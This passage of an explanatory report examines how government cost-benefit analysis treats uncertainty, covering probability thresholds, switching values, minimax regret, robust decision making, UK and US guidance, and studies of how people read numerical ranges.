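| Road | +2 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 90% | −0.2 |
| Tunnel | +40 (70%) or −10 (30%) | 70% | +25 |

The county would build the road, which loses money on average, and reject the tunnel, which gains £25 million on average and can lose only half as much as the road. The rule depends only on how often a project loses money, not on how much it gains or loses.

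If net benefit follows a bell curve, a rule that requires at least an 80% chance of a gain rejects any project whose estimate is less than 0.84 standard deviations above zero. A tunnel with a calibrated estimate of £30 million and a standard deviation of £40 million has a 77% chance of a gain, so it is rejected. If the county has 25 such tunnels with independent errors, their combined expected net benefit is £750 million with a standard deviation of £200 million, and the chance of an overall loss is about 1 in 11,000. The county would therefore reject every tunnel if it considered them one at a time, but approve all 25 as a single proposal.

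The rule also gives promoters a reason to understate the spread. If the analyst reports a standard deviation of £35 million instead of £40 million, the same tunnel passes. Treating related cost items as independent would lower the reported figure by more than that.

A limit on large losses is easier to defend. The OECD mentions "safety first" among the principles that could guide decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a small town has reserves of £15 million and refuses any project with more than a 5% chance of losing more than that. It would reject the road, which has a 10% chance of losing £20 million, but could build the tunnel. However, applying the limit requires estimating the probability of rare, large losses, and a short record of past projects provides little evidence about those.

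### Switching values

A switching value is the level an input must reach to change the decision. HM Treasury calculates one for Willow, the invented option with a net present value of about £580,000. The initial investment could rise from £2,000,000 to £2,582,000 before the net present value fell to zero. The same calculation works for Willow's other inputs. All the figures below are present values.

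| Input | Forecast | Switching value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | £3,540,000 | £2,958,000 | −16% |
| Initial investment | £2,000,000 | £2,582,000 | +29% |
| All running costs | £958,000 | £1,540,000 | +61% |
| Equipment costs alone | £375,000 | £957,000 | +155% |

HM Treasury also tests Willow with equipment costs 20% and 40% higher than forecast, and the net present value falls to £507,000 and £432,000. This test makes the option look safer than it is, because equipment costs matter much less than the benefits or the initial investment. A 16% shortfall in benefits would reduce the net present value to zero.

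To use a switching value, somebody has to judge how likely the change is, and past records can help. Willow's investment cost would have to overrun by 29% to reach its switching value. If Willow were a British road, the chance of that would be between 20% and 50%, because 29% is between the P50 and P80 uplifts for British roads (16% and 37%).

Testing one input at a time also understates the risk. Willow's net present value would stay well above zero if the investment cost rose 15% or if benefits fell 8%, but it would be slightly below zero if both happened.

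Switching values are also useful for effects that nobody can price. Suppose a road scheme costs £3 million more than its measurable benefits but saves a wetland, and 200,000 households live nearby. The scheme is worthwhile if the wetland is worth at least £15 to each household. A minister may find it easier to decide whether £15 is plausible than to say what the wetland is worth.

### Minimax regret

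Sometimes the county has a range but no probabilities. Suppose demand for a new crossing could be low, medium or high, and the county can build a large scheme, a small scheme or nothing. The table gives the net benefits in £ million.

| Option | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large scheme | −100 | 30 | 140 | 23.3 |
| Small scheme | −10 | 25 | 50 | 21.7 |
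| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the county gives the three cases equal weight, the large scheme is slightly better. If it chooses the option with the best worst case, a rule called maximin, it builds nothing. Maximin would stop almost every project, because almost all of them can lose something.

Leonard Savage set out a less pessimistic rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best result the county could have had at that level of demand. With low demand, building nothing would have been best, so the large scheme has a regret of 100. Under the minimax regret rule, the county chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret.

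| Option | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large scheme | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Small scheme | 10 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | 140 | 140 |

The rule favours the small scheme, which never turns out more than £90 million worse than the best choice.

Herman Chernoff, in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954), objected that the rule's choice can change when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a promoter proposes a giant scheme worth −250, −20 or 160 at the three levels of demand. With equal weights it loses £37 million on average. But it raises the best result at high demand to 160, so the small scheme's maximum regret rises from 90 to 110. The large scheme's maximum regret is still 100, and the giant scheme's is 250. The county would therefore switch from the small scheme to the large one, although it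 has learned nothing about demand and neither scheme has changed.

This could easily happen in practice. HM Treasury's template for presenting options includes a row for an option more ambitious than the preferred one. Under minimax regret, a promoter who wanted the large scheme could get it chosen by putting an extravagant option in that row. The extra option would not change how the others rank by expected value.

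### The probabilities behind the choice

Supporters of expected value also argue that rules like minimax regret only hide the probabilities. In the crossing example, the small scheme does £90 million better than the large one if demand is low, £5 million worse if it is medium and £90 million worse if it is high. The small scheme therefore has the higher expected net benefit only if

$$p_{\text{low}} > p_{\text{high}} + \frac{p_{\text{medium}}}{18}$$

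The small scheme has the higher expected benefit only if low demand is at least a little more likely than high demand. If the chances are 10% for low demand, 60% for medium and 30% for high, the large scheme is worth £50 million on average and the small one £29 million. Choosing the small scheme by minimax regret would then cost the county £21 million on average. If the county had written down its probabilities, someone could have checked them against records of past forecasts.

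Probabilities also enter through the choice of cases, because someone has to decide how unlikely a case can be before it is left out. If the analyst defined "low demand" a little less severely, so that the large scheme lost £85 million instead of £100 million, its maximum regret would fall below the small scheme's and the rule would favour the large scheme.

This argument also works against equal weights. With chances of 35%, 33% and 32% for low, medium and high demand, the small scheme has the higher expected net benefit. Nobody could tell these probabilities from equal ones, so the large scheme's £1.7 million advantage under equal weights is too fragile to decide between the schemes. With equal weights, perfect information about demand is worth £33 million, so a good study before building, or a small scheme that the county could enlarge later, would probably be worth more than settling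 which rule to use.

The expected-value argument is weaker where there are no relevant records. HM Treasury says that analysts can't assign probabilities to climate change scenarios. It tells departments to test any proposal that lasts until 2040 or later against both 2°C and 4°C of warming, but doesn't say what to do if one option is best at 2°C and another at 4°C. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) reports that decision science has no consensus method for uncertain catastrophes.

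### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for problems of this kind. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, instead of forecasting the future and finding the best plan for it.

1. Take the plan that the agency already favours.
2. Run it through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
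3. Search the results for the few conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. Change the plan to cope with those conditions, and run the model again.
5. Show the decision maker what each version costs and the conditions under which it still fails.

In *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change for water management agencies in the American west*, Lempert and Groves (2010) used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water supplies east of Los Angeles. They report that the agency's long-range plan could lead to high costs if rainfall declined a great deal, climate change cut imported water by more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater basin.

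They then let the agency adapt the plan as conditions changed, which removed 72% of the high-cost results. Another version of the plan removed more than 80%. In that version the agency sped up its water recycling and an underground water storage programme, monitored the balance of supply and demand, and invested in efficiency and stormwater capture only if it foresaw shortages.

These percentages are shares of model runs, not probabilities. Suppose a plan fails whenever rainfall declines by more than 15%, and the analysts test declines spread evenly from 0% to 20%. The plan fails in 25% of runs. If they test declines from 0% to 40%, it fails in 63% of runs, although the outlook for rainfall is the same. Removing 80% of the bad results is therefore good evidence that a plan copes with more conditions, but it doesn't show that the extra protection is worth its cost.

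The decision maker then has to judge whether the bad conditions are likely enough to matter. In *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) worked out the future conditions under which strengthening the Port of Los Angeles against extreme floods at its next upgrade would pass a cost-benefit test. They then asked whether the evidence made those conditions likely enough to justify the investment. When they compared this method with a full probabilistic analysis, the two led to similar recommendations.

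That result supports both sides. Robust decision making did use probabilities, but at the end, to answer a single question that scientists could discuss. This amounts to finding a switching value for the probability itself. The same approach is possible in the crossing example, where people would only have to agree on whether low demand is clearly more or less likely than high demand, not on three exact probabilities.

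### What the British and American guidance requires

In Britain, HM Treasury published the current edition of the Green Book in February 2026 and has withdrawn the earlier ones. Departments must consider risk and uncertainty when they judge value for money. At a minimum, they should report a sensitivity analysis and switching values for the preferred option. HM Treasury also wants a central estimate with a range around it, and suggests Monte Carlo simulation for proposals with high costs and high risks. It warns that confidence intervals often miss rare, extreme outcomes.

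HM Treasury does not set a required chance of success or recommend minimax regret. It leaves decision makers to consider their own appetite for risk. An invented example from June 2026 shows how this might work. Its options for cleaning up a polluted coast include Beech, which expands an existing clean-up team, and Cherry, which invests in new technology.

| Option | Net present value (£ million) | Lowest | Highest |
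|---|---|---|---|
| Beech | 55 ± 5 | 50 | 60 |
| Cherry | 60 ± 20 | 40 | 80 |

HM Treasury prefers Beech to Cherry because Cherry is riskier. Of the rules above, only maximin supports that choice. Cherry has the higher central estimate and, if the two options' results are independent, the smaller maximum regret (£20 million, compared with £30 million for Beech).

Risk aversion would hardly change the comparison. If every value in Cherry's range is equally likely, its standard deviation is about £11.5 million. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the formula for spreading risk implies that 100,000 residents with incomes of £30,000 would together pay only about £33,000 to avoid that risk, much less than the £5 million they would give up. There are better reasons to reject Cherry. It might cut pollution by only 90% when the objective is 95%, and its cost to the public sector could be £20 million higher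 than expected, which matters under a fixed budget. A department that applied the example's stated reason to other decisions would often turn down the better project.

In the United States, the 1992 circular that OMB reinstated covers public spending, and Circular A-4 covers regulation. On 31 January 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14192* required OMB to revoke the 2023 version of A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB did so in February, less than a year after agencies began using the 2023 version for proposed rules. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) still described the 2023 version as rescinded a year later.

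The 2003 circular goes beyond the British minimum for rules with annual effects of at least $1 billion, for which agencies should present a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainty in benefits and costs. If important effects are not valued in money, agencies should work out how large those effects would have to be to change the sign of the net benefit, which is a switching value under another name. Legal Planet considers the circular's advice on catastrophic risks vague, and possibly out of date even when OMB wrote it.

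The order that restored the circular also imposed a rule that uses neither the range nor the benefits. For every new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten to repeal, and the total added cost of the year's new regulations must be significantly below zero, unless the law requires otherwise. Under this cap, a $100 million regulation counts the same whether its expected benefits are $50 million or $5 billion.

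### An earlier baseline and the evidence on compliance

Wangsness, Rødseth and Minken (2015), in *Håndtering og sammenstilling av usikkerhet i nyttekostnadsanalyser*, compared 19 transport appraisal guidelines from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They did this for the Norwegian road authority, which was revising its own manual.

| What the guidelines recommend | Guidelines (out of 19) |
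|---|---|
| Some method of analysing uncertainty | 18 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 18 |
| Testing the traffic forecast | 15 |
| Testing the discount rate | 8 |
| Showing uncertainty in the summary table | 7 |

All the countries recommended examining the uncertainty in construction costs, though some did so in their project management guidance. So analysts in 2015 usually had to study the uncertainty, but in most countries they could leave it out of the one table a minister was likely to read. Britain's 2026 template improves on this by including a space for uncertainty beside each type of effect.

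Wangsness and colleagues also held a workshop where 15 specialists, mostly from Norwegian transport agencies and research institutes, compared four new designs for the summary table with the existing one, which showed no uncertainty. The group favoured showing a worst case, a most likely case and a best case for every option, with investment costs on a separate line. Wangsness and colleagues suggested giving those costs as P15, P50 and P85.

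This format is simple, but readers could easily misunderstand the extremes. Suppose the worst case combines four inputs, each set so that the actual value has a 15% chance of being worse. The chance that all four are that bad is about 1 in 2,000 if the inputs are independent, but much higher if they tend to move together. A minister can't tell from the table whether the worst case is a remote possibility or a serious risk.

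Wangsness and colleagues recommend that analysts choosing which inputs to vary give priority to those that people can later observe, such as minutes saved, over those they cannot, such as the value of a statistical life. An agency that follows this advice can eventually compare its ranges with the actual outcomes.

Most of the evidence on compliance concerns the quality of economic analysis in general, not the treatment of uncertainty. Bull and Ellig (2017), in *Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, concluded that American agencies often produce mediocre analysis for major regulations. They considered whether courts should review it, which would require standards that judges could check without subject expertise. Robinson argues in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that guidance such as Circular A-4 is not sufficient by itself.

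The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports that American agencies sometimes identify an economic effect but don't quantify it, even though evidence exists, and that they do this more often for benefits than for costs. Suppose a regulation costs $100 million and has measured benefits of $80 million to $130 million. The agency would report a net benefit between −$20 million and +$30 million. If it left out health benefits worth about $40 million, the true range is about +$20 million to +$70 million. No decision rule can correct for this, because the whole reported range is about $40 million too low.

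In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists a continued over-emphasis on benefit-cost ratios in decision making. The warning against threshold ratios in the 2026 edition of the Green Book was a response to this. HM Treasury's guidance included uncertainty analysis long before the review, and it is too early to know whether officials have changed their habits.

### How people respond to ranges

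Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, calls reporting exact predictions without any sign of uncertainty "incredible certitude". He retells a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who is supposed to have told an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) cites the US Congressional Budget Office's March 2010 forecast that the health care reform then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although the forecast depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would react to a complicated new law.

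Manski objects that people who mistake a prediction for a fact see no reason to do more research or to diversify across several policies. Ignoring the value of information leads to the same losses. Officials sometimes answer that the public would stop trusting them if they admitted how uncertain their figures were, and psychologists have tested this claim.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as global warming and immigration, some with the uncertainty stated as a numerical range or in words, and some without. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words.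 This is good evidence for using ranges rather than phrases such as "very uncertain estimates", which appears in HM Treasury's own example of a summary table.

Unlike those experiments, the three that Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) report in *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* gave participants a decision to make. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and could either pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Some also saw how uncertain it was, and others got advice on whether to salt.

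People who saw the uncertainty made better decisions overall than people who saw a single temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. They more often salted when they should have and saved their money when salting was unnecessary. When the forecasts became less accurate, people with a single temperature grew reluctant to act on them, while those who had seen the uncertainty kept using them. They probably chose better because a manager needs to know the chance of ice. If salting costs £1,000 and the penalty is £6,000, she should salt whenever that chance is above one in six, even if the most likely temperature is above freezing.

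These managers got quick feedback on many similar nights. A minister who chooses a railway may never learn whether the range was right, so the result may not carry over to large projects.

A bare range also leaves readers to guess which values within it are more likely. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory report three studies of how people interpret numerical ranges. People differed a great deal in how likely they thought the middle was compared with the ends. They were more likely to assume a roughly bell-shaped distribution if the range came with a best estimate, and simple graphs reduced the disagreement. Cherry's "£60 million (± £20 million)" includes a best estimate, but HM Treasury's example doesn't give the probability that the true value falls outside the range.

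The decision can also depend on which figure regulators use. *Economic evaluation under ambiguity and structural uncertainties* examines regulators who must approve or reject medical technologies when the evidence gives only a range. The paper is theoretical and mainly predicts that regulators may make mistakes if they see a cost-effectiveness ratio and the health benefit is uncertain. Suppose a treatment costs an extra £3,200 and adds between 0.1 and 0.3 years of healthy life, which the health service values at £20,000 a year. The cost per year of healthy life is between £10,667 and £32,000, and a regulator who uses the middle of that range, £21,333, would reject the treatment. The net benefit is between −£1,200 and +£2,800, and a regulator who uses the middle of that range, +£800, would approve it.
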